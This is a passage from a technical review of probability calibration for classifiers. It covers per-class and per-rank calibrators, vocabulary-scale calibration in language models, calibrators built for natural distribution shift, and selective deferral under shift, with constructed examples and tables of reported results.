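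Class-wise ECE has a different weakness. It mostly reflects whether near-zero probabilities are accurate, because for any one ImageNet class, a good classifier gives about 999 images a near-zero probability for every one it gives a high probability. Estimates of full calibration error also get worse. In simulations by Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (*Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, 2019), the standard estimate increasingly overstated the error as the number of classes grew, and was high even for perfectly calibrated models.

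### Giving each class its own parameters

Whether per-class parameters overfit depends on more than the number of classes. On ImageNet, vector scaling had a higher ECE than temperature scaling in five of the six model families that Le Coz and colleagues tested, which they attribute to overfitting. On ImageNet-21K, vector scaling had a much lower ECE than temperature scaling, at 2.52% against 8.69% for MobileNetV3 and 2.38% against 8.92% for ViT-B/16. Both datasets provide 25 calibration images per class, so the ratio of parameters to data was the same.

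Le Coz and colleagues reduced overfitting in vector scaling by penalizing multipliers far from 1 and using the yes-or-no loss. On ImageNet ResNets, these two changes together cut its ECE from 2.77% to 1.67%. In the test with the 101-layer ResNet, this version overtook yes-or-no temperature scaling once it had about 15,000 calibration images.

Dirichlet calibration was much less reliable. Its fitting procedure sometimes diverged, and the same changes could make the result worse:

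| Data and model | ECE: no correction | ECE: Dirichlet | ECE: Dirichlet, both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CLIP | 1.96% | 32.03% | 67.65% |
| ImageNet-21K, MobileNetV3 | 12.34% | 58.84% | 81.16% |
| ImageNet-21K, ViT-B/16 | 6.27% | 8.22% | 3.20% |

Dirichlet calibration also did poorly with many classes in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021), which tested calibrated probabilities by how well they predict the losses from decisions based on them. It helped with about ten classes but did much worse with a thousand, even with 40,000 calibration images.

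A better penalty can let a calibration method fit many parameters without overfitting. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) applies temperature scaling first and then fits a full matrix, with separate penalties on three groups of parameters: the multipliers for each class, the offsets, and the entries that let one class's logit affect another's probability. Each penalty grows with the number of parameters in its group and shrinks as the calibration set grows, so the method stays close to temperature scaling when there is little data.

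For the third group, the penalty has a weight proportional to

(K(K − 1))^ρ / n^τ

where n is the number of calibration cases and ρ and τ are positive constants. If ρ = 1, going from 10 to 100 classes with the same n makes this penalty 110 times as strong.

The table shows the change in log loss (cross-entropy) for a 110-layer ResNet on two datasets. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Calibrator | Parameters at K = 100 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
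|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | −0.149 | −0.602 |
| Vector scaling | 200 | −0.150 | −0.598 |
| Matrix scaling, no penalty | 10,100 | −0.146 | +35.361 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 10,100 | −0.149 | +0.400 |
| Structured matrix scaling | 10,100 | −0.155 | −0.608 |

The choice of calibrator hardly mattered with ten classes, but with a hundred, matrix scaling without a penalty had a higher log loss than a uniform guess, which scores 4.61. Structured matrix scaling avoided this problem, but its log loss was only 0.006 lower than temperature scaling's. Its advantage was much larger on LeNet-5, a small, older network, where it lowered log loss on CIFAR-100 by 0.273, compared with 0.134 for temperature scaling.

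Berta and colleagues used vector scaling with the same kind of penalty on ImageNet, because a full matrix would have had over a million parameters. This did slightly better than temperature scaling on both networks tested. Without the penalty, vector scaling did worse than no calibration on one of them.

Structured matrix scaling also came first on average over the three main multiclass benchmarks in *CalArena*. There, Berta and colleagues compared it with the best per-class method, which fits a smooth curve for each class. On tabular datasets with three classes, it beat the per-class method less than half the time, but its win rate rose as they added datasets with more classes. These rankings are for calibration of the whole probability vector and could differ for top-class calibration.

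### Giving each rank its own parameters

Zhang and colleagues avoid class-specific parameters in another way. Their calibrator sorts the logits within each prediction, then applies a separate multiplier and offset to each rank. The highest logit gets the same multiplier and offset whether it belongs to "cat" or "dog", so every calibration case helps fit every parameter. The calibrator still has 2K parameters, but neither the multipliers nor the offsets may decrease from lower ranks to higher ones.

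This constraint is meant to preserve the order of the classes, but the proof fails for negative logits. Multiplying logits of −2 and −1 by 1 and 3 gives −2 and −3, which reverses their order. Subtracting the lowest logit from all of them first would fix this without changing the original probabilities.

The best version on ImageNet reached an ECE of 0.61% for Inception v3, a convolutional network, compared with 18.27% before calibration, 5.41% with temperature scaling and 27.93% with vector scaling. But for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, its ECE was 1.79%, higher than the 0.67% reached by a small neural network built to preserve the order of the classes.

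On Inception v3, performance held up with a tenth of the usual 25,000 calibration images, or 2.5 per class. Most of the low-ranked logits were also unnecessary. For two ResNets on ImageNet, ECE stayed stable as long as the calibrator used at least the top 300 of the 1,000 logits, and it rose rapidly below 200. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the top 400 when there are more than 500 classes, which cut the fitting time from as much as 55 minutes to about three.

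### Vocabularies as very large sets of classes

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Each prediction is a classification with every token in the vocabulary as a class. According to *Full-ECE* (2024), the number of classes K is typically in the hundreds of thousands, and some classes are far more common than others.

Top-class calibration can be too weak for a language model that samples its text, because the model often picks a token other than the most likely one. Class-wise ECE covers every token but has very little data on the rare ones. Full-ECE pools the probabilities of all tokens into shared bins. Its goal of "full calibration" is much weaker than full calibration of the probability vector, because errors on different tokens can cancel within a bin.

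Pooling also makes the scale hard to interpret. At each position, the absolute differences between the probabilities and the outcomes (1 for the true token, 0 for the rest) add up to at most 2. Averaged over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the error can't exceed 0.002%, however bad the model is. In *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Kumar and Sarawagi had already warned that ECE is uninformative when applied to every vocabulary probability as if it were a separate prediction.

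*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) instead compares the average entropy of a model's predictions, which measures how uncertain they are, with the model's average log loss on real text. The two are equal for a calibrated model. This comparison needs no bins and no separate estimate for each token, but overconfidence in some contexts can cancel underconfidence in others.

Vocabulary size may also affect how confident a model can become. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that label smoothing improved calibration less in smaller language models. The paper's explanation is that a model with a narrow final layer and a large vocabulary struggles to concentrate its probability on a few tokens. Such a model is less prone to overconfidence, so label smoothing, which penalises overconfidence, has less to correct. Among models with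 final layers of similar width, Gemma-2B had the largest vocabulary, and label smoothing changed it less than LLaMA3.2-1B. The two models differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence for an effect of vocabulary size alone.

### Separating the number of classes from the dataset

Almost all these comparisons change the dataset along with K, which changes the number of calibration images per class, among other things. CIFAR-10 has 500 per class and CIFAR-100 has 50. A 200-species bird dataset listed in *h-calibration* has about 14, fewer than ImageNet's 25, although ImageNet has five times as many classes.

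Accuracy usually changes too, and it limits how large ECE can be. Confidence can't exceed 1, so a classifier that is overconfident at every confidence level has an ECE of at most one minus its accuracy. That is 5% for a classifier with 95% accuracy and 30% for one with 70%. Adding classes can therefore raise ECE simply by making the task harder.

The model can matter more than either. On the same thousand ImageNet classes, Le Coz and colleagues measured an uncorrected ECE of 2.71% for an 18-layer ResNet and 41.15% for a 50-layer ResNet. The 50-layer network was severely underconfident, and it accounts for most of the 15.26% ResNet average in the earlier table.

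*Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) reports a comparison that had the same problem. Calibration got worse as the researchers increased the weight of a penalty during training, both with 10 classes and with 47, but a measure of classification quality improved only with 10. Most of the ten-class tests used reduced or noisy data, while the 47-class test used a full dataset. The researchers concluded that they could not separate the effect of class count from the way they had made each task difficult.

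The closest test with fixed models uses systems such as CLIP, which can switch to a new list of class names without retraining. *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) fitted temperatures for such models on CIFAR-10's ten classes, and these still improved calibration considerably on much longer lists from ImageNet. The study also labelled ImageNet photographs with either broad classes, such as "bag", or narrow ones, such as "backpack". A temperature fitted on the broad classes worked almost as well on the narrow ones as a temperature fitted on the narrow classes themselves, and vice versa.

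Adding calibration images beyond the first 40 to 50 brought little improvement, even with 1,000 classes, most of which then had no calibration image. For these models, the best temperature seems to depend only weakly on the list of classes. However, the test pictures also differed in style from the calibration pictures, and the experiments tested whether a temperature carries over but did not measure how ECE changes with the number of classes.

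*Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021), a study of network architectures, has a cleaner design. It cut ImageNet down to random subsets of 100, 10, 5 and 2 classes and compared 500 architectures on each. Removing classes also removes images, so the study included a control experiment to separate the two effects. It found that the number of classes strongly affected which architectures did best, but it measured error rates, not calibration.

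The same design would work for calibration if researchers also accounted for accuracy, which rises when there are fewer classes to confuse. They would need one series of tests with a fixed number of calibration images per class and another with a fixed total, because the number of classes cannot change while both stay the same.

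## Calibration tests on naturally occurring shifts

When a model is used at a new hospital, the patients, the scanner, the tissue stain and the share of people who are sick can all change at once, whereas artificial corruption changes only the image. A natural shift also has no severity scale, and measuring its effect requires newly labelled data because existing labels can't be reused.

Natural shifts can greatly reduce accuracy even when the images look ordinary. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a network that detects tumours in patches of lymph-node tissue was 96.6% accurate on new patches from its three training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% accurate on patches from two other hospitals. The task has two classes, so guessing gives about 50%.

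Blur and noise remove detail, which often lowers confidence along with accuracy. A different scanner or stain can produce a sharp image that the network misclassifies with high confidence. A calibrator that works on corrupted images may therefore fail on images from a new hospital.

### How calibrators built for shift work

One approach is to make a calibration set that resembles the target. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, pixelated 5,000 labelled images at five strengths and fitted a temperature on each of the six resulting sets, including the clean originals. They then measured the model's average confidence on unlabelled target images and used the temperature from the set with the closest average confidence. About 100 target images were enough.

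This assumes that equal average confidence means similar accuracy. If the tumour detector were equally confident at both new hospitals, both would get the same temperature, even though its accuracy differs by 11 percentage points. Something similar seems to have happened on Office-Home, which shows 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles. In four of the twelve changes of style, matching gave exactly the same ECE as ordinary temperature scaling, which would happen if it chose the clean set as the closest. One of these was the change from artistic images to clip art, with an ECE of 28.1%. The models had trained on unlabelled target images, which may have kept their confidence high.

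Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, also rely on average confidence but leave the images undistorted. They fit one calibrator on the ordinary calibration set and another on a hard subset with ten wrong predictions for every correct one. The ordinary calibrator gets the weight

α = (average confidence on target) / (average confidence on calibration set)

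and the hard one gets 1 − α. For temperature scaling, the combined temperature T satisfies

1/T = α/T_easy + (1 − α)/T_hard

If average confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.60, α is 0.75, and fitted temperatures of 1.2 and 3 combine to 1.41. On data like the source, α is close to 1 and the calibrator hardly changes. Zou and colleagues found that the computed α was close to the best weight for moderate shifts but further from it for the hardest datasets.

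Labelled data from several sources make it possible to learn how the temperature should vary. In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (Yu, Bates and colleagues, 2022), each source, such as one hospital or one laboratory experiment, is called a domain. The method has three steps:

1. Fit a separate temperature on each domain.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts an image's domain temperature from the features in the network's second-to-last layer.
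3. For each new image, predict a temperature from its features and apply it.

Yu and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the calibration map's error on a new domain. The bound is the sum of the map's error on the old domains, the distance between the new inputs and the closest mixture of old ones, the error that the best single map would make on both the old and new domains, and a term for limited data. The method should therefore work best when the new domain resembles a blend of the old ones and the same correction suits them all. Roschewitz and colleagues call it highly impractical to require several labelled domains that capture the shifts seen in deployment.

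Distance from the training data can replace the extra domains. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, take the features of an image at several layers of the network and measure the distance s from each to its k-th nearest training example. The temperature is then

T = w₀ + w₁s₁ + … + w_L s_L

with weights fitted on ordinary calibration data. The weights on the distances can't be negative, so being unusual can never make a prediction more confident. The adjusted logits then go to a second calibrator, such as temperature scaling.

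Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, adjust the temperature by the energy of the logits instead:

F = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Energy retains information that the softmax discards. Logits of (10, 5, 5) and (5, 0, 0) both give a confidence of 0.987, but their energies are −10.01 and −5.01. Correct predictions tend to have lower energy. Kim and Kwon fit one bell curve to the energies of correct predictions and another to those of wrong ones. They start from the ordinary temperature, lower it for an image whose energy is typical of correct predictions, and raise it for an image whose energy is typical of wrong ones. To fit the curve for wrong predictions, they add images that belong to none of the classes, such as close-ups of textures, and count every prediction on them as wrong.

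### What the designers found

The table gives ECE in percent on natural shifts, measured by each method's designers. RxRx1 contains microscope images of cells from separate laboratory experiments, and GLDv2 contains photographs of landmarks. ImageNet-R contains paintings, graffiti, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

| Method | Data and network | No correction | Temperature scaling | New method |
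|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched set | ImageNet-Sketch, ResNet-50 | 22.3 | 16.1 | 10.7 |
| Matched set | Office-Home, average of 12 shifts | 14.0 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| Easy and hard calibrators | ImageNet-Sketch, ResNet-152 | 24.6 | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| Easy and hard calibrators | ImageNet-R, ResNet-152 | 17.9 | 10.5 | 6.7 |
| Several domains | RxRx1, ResNet-50 | 26.2 | 13.8 | 5.3 |
| Several domains | GLDv2, ResNet-50 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 9.8 |
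| Energy | ImageNet-Sketch, DenseNet-201 | 28.1 | 25.6 | 17.1 |
| Energy | ImageNet-R, DenseNet-201 | 26.8 | 24.4 | 15.2 |

Most of the methods improved on temperature scaling, but they also used additional data. Matching and the easy-and-hard method use unlabelled target images, the multi-domain method uses labels from several domains, and the energy method uses unrelated images. On sketches, the best results still left an average gap of about ten percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

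On Office-Home, pooling all six of Salvador and colleagues' calibration sets worked better than choosing one, and lowered average ECE to 12.5% without using the target images to choose a temperature. TransCal, which uses importance weighting, lowered it further to 11.3%, but on ImageNet-Sketch it raised ECE from 22.3% without correction to 52.2%. Salvador and colleagues attribute similar failures on corrupted images to poor estimates of the importance weights when source and target differ greatly.

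The density-based method is missing from the table because Tomani and colleagues measured calibration error only on clean and corrupted images. The method helped in most cases on those images. For a large pretrained ResNet, it cut average ECE from 6.6% to 3.8% when combined with a calibrator that fits smooth curves. For a vision transformer, the best combination lowered ECE only slightly, from 3.8% uncorrected to 3.3%.

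### Eight tasks and 420 models

Roschewitz and colleagues, who were not promoting a calibrator of their own, ran the broadest comparison on natural shifts. It covered eight tasks, four of them medical.

| Task | K | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| CameLyon: tumour tissue | 2 | Hospital and staining |
| CXR: disease on chest X-rays | 2 | Scanner, patients, share with disease |
| EMBED: breast density on mammograms | 4 | Scanner |
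| RETINA: diabetic eye disease | 5 | Equipment, patients, class frequencies |
| Living17: photographs of living things | 17 | Subgroups within each class |
| Entity30: photographs of varied things | 30 | Subgroups within each class |
| iCam: animals on wildlife cameras | 182 | Location, class frequencies |
| DomainNet: photographs to drawings, paintings and clip art | 345 | Image style, class frequencies |

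For each task, they trained six architectures from scratch with each of five training losses, which gives 240 models. The other 180 are fine-tuned foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of images. They fine-tuned four of these for each everyday task and five for each medical one, again with five losses.

The losses were cross-entropy, label smoothing, entropy regularisation (which rewards spread-out predictions), focal loss (which gives less weight to examples the model already gets right with high confidence), and label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation. Without post-hoc calibration, the combination gave models trained from scratch the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and half the ECE of cross-entropy on Living17 and Entity30. After post-hoc calibration, no loss was consistently better than cross-entropy, so an engineer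 who plans to calibrate afterwards has little reason to change the loss.

### Adding unrelated images

The ten post-hoc calibrators included temperature scaling, isotonic regression and the energy method. Kim and Kwon had used texture photographs with the energy method but not with the methods they compared it to, so Roschewitz and colleagues tested the calibrators both with and without the photographs. To fit temperature scaling with textures, they added the photographs to the calibration set and labelled each one as equally likely to belong to every class.

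For single models, the textures mattered more than the choice of calibrator. On all eight tasks, the calibrators that used textures had the best ECE and Brier scores under shift, whatever the training loss. Plain temperature scaling with textures gave the most consistent results and was at least as good as the energy method. In significance tests on the models trained from scratch, calibrators with textures differed from those without, but not from one another. These tests give no reason to prefer a more complicated calibrator with textures over a simpler one, though they don't prove that the two perform equally well.

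The textures did not need to resemble the task's images, as the same photographs helped with both mammograms and wildlife. The best number of textures varied between tasks, but a set about 10% as large as the calibration set usually gave a good balance between source and target calibration. Kim and Kwon had used from 2% on CIFAR-10 to 28% on ImageNet.

On five tasks (Living17, Entity30, CameLyon, CXR and RETINA), better calibration under shift tended to come with worse calibration on source data, where the calibrators that used textures sometimes had much higher ECE.

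### Why textures can help, and when they hurt

The effect comes from how the texture images are labeled. Cross-entropy on a texture image is lowest when all K probabilities are equal, which requires an infinite temperature, so each such image raises the fitted temperature and lowers confidence.

A constructed example shows the size of the pull. Suppose a model gives every image, textures included, one high logit and K − 1 equal lower ones, and is right on a fraction a of the source images. If the textures number r times the calibration images, the fitted confidence is

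(a + r/K) / (1 + r)

With ten classes, 80% accuracy and 10% textures, this is (0.80 + 0.01)/1.1 = 0.74, while ordinary temperature scaling gives 0.80. If confidence stays the same under shift:

| Data | Accuracy | ECE, ordinary scaling | ECE, with textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Slight shift | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Larger shift | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Textures lower confidence by about six percentage points, so they improve calibration once accuracy has dropped by more than about three points and worsen it when the drop is smaller. They carry no information about the new hospital or scanner, so the reduction is fixed. It suits these tests because the shifts usually made models overconfident.

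For models that start out underconfident, the allowance hurts calibration most when the new data are much like the old, but it can help under severe shift. For the newer model in the earlier constructed example, ordinary scaling raises confidence on clean images from 0.76 to 0.85, which matches its accuracy. With 10% textures, confidence rises only to 0.77, which leaves an ECE of 0.08. Under the severe shift, however, textures would reduce ECE from 0.17 to 0.07.

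Fitting a single temperature on textures corrects only the level of confidence, since one temperature barely changes how cases rank by confidence. The energy and density methods give each image its own temperature, so they could also improve the ranking. Roschewitz and colleagues measured ECE and the Brier score but did not test deferral.

### Where the results disagree

In Kim and Kwon's test of DenseNet-201 on ImageNet-R, the energy method's ECE was nine percentage points lower than that of temperature scaling. The comparison by Roschewitz and colleagues suggests that much of this advantage came from the textures, and Kim and Kwon's own ImageNet results support this. Averaged over clean and corrupted images, the same network had an ECE of 5.49% with either temperature scaling or the energy method without unrelated images, and 4.92% with the energy method when unrelated images were included.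 On CIFAR-10, however, the energy score lowered ECE from 9.30% to 5.44% without unrelated images, and adding them lowered it further to 4.47%.

The density-based method also did worse on natural shifts than its designers' tests suggested. Roschewitz and colleagues found that it helped substantially on mammograms from new scanners, made little difference on Living17, Entity30 and chest X-rays, and worsened calibration on tumour tissue when combined with some calibrators, including the energy method. Natural shift may not be the only reason, since Kim and Kwon had already combined the density and energy methods on corrupted images and found that the combination did better than energy alone on CIFAR-100 but worse on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

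Roschewitz and colleagues did not test matched calibration sets, the easy-and-hard method or multi-domain scaling, so the evidence for these still comes from their designers. The first two may have an advantage over textures because they lower confidence more when the target looks harder and hardly at all when it looks like the source, while textures lower confidence by the same rule everywhere. In Zou and colleagues' test on ordinary ImageNet images, the easy-and-hard method stayed very close to the calibrators it was built on.

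### Foundation models and ensembles

Fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, whichever calibrator Roschewitz and colleagues used. The difference was clearest in the Brier score, which also reflects their higher accuracy, but it appeared in ECE too. Model size does not explain the difference, since larger models trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated than smaller ones, and a vision transformer with foundation-model pretraining did better than one of the same size without it. Textures still helped the foundation models, and temperature scaling with textures had the best average of source and target calibration on six of the eight tasks.

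Roschewitz and colleagues averaged the predictions of three models at a time, and these ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their members. The best approach was to fit an ordinary temperature for each member before averaging. Fitting one temperature after averaging gave better calibration on source data but worse calibration under shift. Contrary to the advice for single models, adding textures often made the ensembles' calibration worse on both source and shifted data, and it clearly harmed calibration under shift on the retina, mammogram and tumour tasks. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, with each member calibrated before averaging, gave the best results overall.

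This may be because averaging lowers confidence when models disagree. Suppose three calibrated models each give their chosen class a probability of 0.80 and divide the rest evenly between two others. If two choose class A and the third chooses class B, the averaged probability of class A is (0.80 + 0.80 + 0.10)/3 = 0.57. An ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the average confidence of its members, and it falls below that average whenever they choose different classes. Averaging therefore makes some allowance for shift, which grows with disagreement. Calibrating after averaging removes part of this allowance to fit the source data, while textures add a second allowance that can make confidence too low.

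### Class count in these tests

The study includes tasks with 182 and 345 classes, but it cannot show how the number of classes affects calibration under shift because the tasks also differ in other ways. The wildlife task changes the camera locations, and DomainNet replaces photographs with drawings. Both also change the class frequencies, while the two-class tasks use different kinds of image. Any of these differences could explain a gap in ECE between tumour tissue and DomainNet. The results do show that textures can help with both few and many classes.

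The number of classes may still affect how many textures to add. In the constructed example, adding 10% textures lowers confidence from 0.80 to 0.77 with two classes, 0.74 with ten and 0.73 with 345. The drop is smaller with two classes because a uniform label still gives the predicted class a probability of one half. The results for ten and 345 classes are close, so the same percentage should have a similar effect with hundreds of classes as with ten, if the models are otherwise alike.

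### Studies from 2026

Recent work on satellite and aerial images qualifies the findings about foundation models, because pretraining on images closer to the task did not protect calibration. Lehmann and colleagues trained small classifiers on top of 16 frozen image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features. They then tested them under simulated cloud and other disturbances rather than natural shifts. On two datasets where every encoder received the same colour images, encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and general-purpose encoders both had an ECE of about 2% on clean images. Under heavy cloud, ECE rose to 44% for the specialised encoders and 25% for the general-purpose ones.

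Ensembles also failed to offset the damage in that study, possibly because the encoder stayed frozen, so their members shared the same features and were likely to make the same mistakes. Roschewitz and colleagues instead combined separately trained networks. The satellite study did find a similar conflict between source and target calibration. A Gaussian-process classifier, which accounts for how close an input is to the training examples, roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

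*Prompt tuning* adapts a model such as CLIP by learning a small input instead of retraining the whole network. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) introduces a calibration method for models tuned this way and reports consistent improvements on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. As with the earlier remedies, the method's designers produced the evidence. ImageNet-A is also a weak test of calibration for models that get most of its images wrong, as the ResNet discussed earlier does.

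*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) compares label-free methods with a calibrator trained with target labels on real-world covariate shifts. An operator without labels could not train this calibrator, but it gives an estimate of how much calibration error could still be removed. The same comparison would be useful in other studies.

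## Deferral experiments under distribution shift

Deferral may still work when a model is poorly calibrated after a shift. It can fail if confidence no longer ranks errors below correct answers, because no threshold then separates them. Even if the ranking holds, errors can become more common at every confidence level, so that a threshold chosen on data from before the shift accepts too many of them.

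The constructed example below has 1,000 cases at three confidence levels. The operator wants at most 10% of answered cases to be wrong and has used source data to choose a confidence threshold of 0.80.

| Confidence | Cases | Errors: source | Errors: shift A | Errors: shift B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 25 | 40 | 125 |
| 0.85 | 300 | 45 | 90 | 75 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 80 | 120 | 50 |

On the source data, the classifier answers the 800 cases that meet its confidence threshold and gets 70 wrong (8.8%). After shift A, the same threshold gives an error rate of 16.3%. Raising it to 0.90 lowers the rate to 8%, but the classifier then answers only 500 cases. After shift B, the error rate is 25% at any threshold. Overall accuracy (75%) and the distribution of confidence values are the same after both shifts, so an operator without target labels cannot tell from confidence which shift has occurred.

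### Why an error guarantee lapses

Some thresholds come with a statistical guarantee. Geifman and El-Yaniv, in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), showed how to choose one that keeps the error rate among answered cases below a target with high probability. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, applies the same idea in four steps:

1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds before looking at any calibration labels.
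2. For each threshold, count the calibration cases it answers, m, and the errors among them, k.
3. Find the error rate U at which k or fewer errors in m cases would have only a small probability δ′. The true error rate is unlikely to be above U.
4. Among the thresholds with U below the target, choose the one that answers the most cases.

Gogulapati tested 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration-set size, and set δ′ to 0.05/315 so that all 315 limits hold at once with 95% probability. The classifier was a ResNet-18 with 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the confidence threshold chosen for a 5% target error rate, it answered 845 of 1,000 calibration images and got 15 wrong, which gives an upper limit on the error rate of U = 4.04%. On 10,000 clean test images, it answered 84.8% and got 2.06% of those wrong.

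The guarantee holds only if future images come from the same population as the calibration images. Suppose that 800 of the 845 answered images had been sharp, with 8 errors, and 45 had been blurred, with 7 errors. If half of the answered images in use are blurred, the error rate becomes

0.5 × 8/800 + 0.5 × 7/45 = 8.3%

This is well above the 5% target, although the classifier is exactly as good on each kind of image as before. The calculation of U does not reflect the change. A larger calibration set would not help, because it would only move U closer to the source error rate of 1.8%.

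Running the procedure again on labelled target data would restore the guarantee. Gogulapati's clean-data results give a rough idea of how the number of labels affects the share of images answered. With 250 labels, the classifier answered 70.8% of test images at the confidence threshold that met the 5% target, compared with 80.4% for 500 labels and 84.8% for 1,000. A classifier that makes more errors after a shift would have to defer more.

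### Where shift enters the error budget

Rabanser and Papernot break poor deferral down into an error budget, starting from a perfect ranking, which puts every case the classifier gets right ahead of every case it gets wrong. If the classifier is right on a share a of all cases, this ranking gives an accuracy among answered cases of 1 at any answer rate c up to a, and a/c above that. The gap is the difference between this ideal accuracy and the classifier's real accuracy at the same answer rate. In the constructed example, the gap at an answer rate of 50% is 0.08 after shift A and 0.25 after shift B.

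Their upper bound on the gap is a sum of five terms:

- noise, the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the answered cases
- approximation error, meant to capture how far the trained classifier falls short of the best possible one on those cases
- ranking error, the accuracy lost by not answering the cases that are most likely to be right
- sampling error, which shrinks as 1/√n for a test set of n cases
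- a remainder for imperfect training and distribution shift

Shift has its own term only if the analyst measures the other four terms on source data, because measurements on target data already include its effects. Under Shift B, the gap is ranking error if something in the images reveals which predictions are wrong, and a better score than confidence could reduce it. Otherwise, the gap is noise, which no score can reduce.

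The budget works better as a checklist than as a calculation because the published bound can fail. For two classes, the approximation term compares the probability that the prediction is right with the probability of class 1. These are equal whenever the classifier predicts class 1, even if that prediction is bad. If a classifier always predicts class 1 but the true chance of class 1 is 10%, its gap at an answer rate of 5% is 0.9, while the noise, approximation and ranking terms add up to only 0.1. Measuring approximation error as lost accuracy would repair the bound, because noise and approximation would then add up to the whole error rate among answered cases, which is always at least as large as the gap.

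The gap is also measured with a threshold recomputed on the new data to give the desired answer rate, so it can reveal a ranking failure but not the failure of a threshold set before the shift. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, the gap widened as CIFAR-10 images became more corrupted and also on tumour images from a new hospital.

### Sixteen encoders under cloud, noise and blur

Lehmann and colleagues also measured deferral in their study of satellite and aerial image classifiers. Their four datasets have 10 to 45 classes. Of the 16 frozen encoders, eight were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven were pretrained on ordinary photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline. The researchers fitted a temperature for each classifier on 400 clean images, then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels. The cloud covered about 20%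 of the pixels at level 1 and all of them at level 5.

They measured ranking by excess AURC, which is the AURC minus that of a perfect ranking at the same accuracy. It equals Rabanser and Papernot's gap averaged over all answer rates. The table gives averages over the 16 encoders before temperature scaling. The last column follows from accuracy a, because a random ranking has an excess AURC of −a ln a.

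| Test images | Accuracy | ECE | Excess AURC | Excess AURC of a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.038 | 0.146 |
| Blur, level 5 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.148 | 0.355 |
| Cloud, level 3 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.187 | 0.367 |
| Cloud, level 5 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.201 | 0.285 |

Excess AURC rose fivefold between clean images and heavy cloud, but part of that rise comes from the fall in accuracy. A random ranking's excess AURC would also have risen, from 0.146 on clean images to 0.367 at cloud level 3. The confidence ranking's excess AURC was 26% of the random value on clean images, 51% at level 3 and 71% at level 5, so the ranking became much worse but was still better than chance on average. The true percentages are somewhat higher, because these were calculated from average accuracy rather than each encoder's own.

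The same formula explains why excess AURC started to improve after level 2 of sensor noise, even though accuracy fell to 0.15 at level 3 and 0.08 at level 5. Lehmann and colleagues point out that confidence had not recovered. Once accuracy is below about 0.37, a further fall narrows the gap between a random and a perfect ranking. This may also be why more accurate encoders tended to have better excess AURC on clean images but often worse under heavy cloud and noise.

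Lehmann and colleagues also deferred the least confident 10% of images. The resulting gain in accuracy fell towards zero as corruption increased. They take this as evidence that deferral had stopped working, but the gain would have shrunk even with a perfect choice of images to defer. If accuracy is a and at least 10% of predictions are wrong, a perfect choice adds only a/9, which is 9 percentage points on clean images and less than 2 at cloud level 5. The gain became slightly negative for the random-filter baseline under cloud and for three satellite encoders under noise. This is stronger evidence of a ranking failure, because deferring at random would have been better for these models.

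### Confidence that barely falls

Almost every encoder became overconfident, so average confidence must have been close to accuracy plus ECE. By that estimate, it was about 0.69 at cloud level 3, where accuracy had dropped to 0.34, and 0.65 at level 5, where accuracy had dropped to 0.15. Under the heaviest noise, estimated confidence was about 0.75 and accuracy was 0.08.

Temperature scaling had little effect on ECE averaged across encoders, lowering it by 0.003 at cloud level 1 and raising it by 0.006 at level 3 and 0.010 at level 5. Lehmann and colleagues report that scaling starts to raise ECE at level 4, but the averages for both groups of pretrained encoders were already slightly worse at level 3. Scaling still improved average log loss at level 5, though nearly all of the improvement came from one encoder, Prithvi. At level 3, scaling hurt Swin-Tiny most, raising its ECE from 0.09,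 the lowest of any encoder, to about 0.16. A temperature below 1 would produce this pattern, as it did for the underconfident ImageNet models.

Confident errors matter most for deferral. Lehmann and colleagues counted predictions that were wrong, had confidence above 0.9, and came from images whose features had moved more than the median distance from their clean versions. These made up 9.9% of test images on average. The figure was 14% for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 6% for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. With a deferral threshold of 0.9, the model would answer all of these images, so at least 9.9% of its answers would be wrong on average. The real rate is probably much higher, since the count leaves out confident errors on images whose features moved less.

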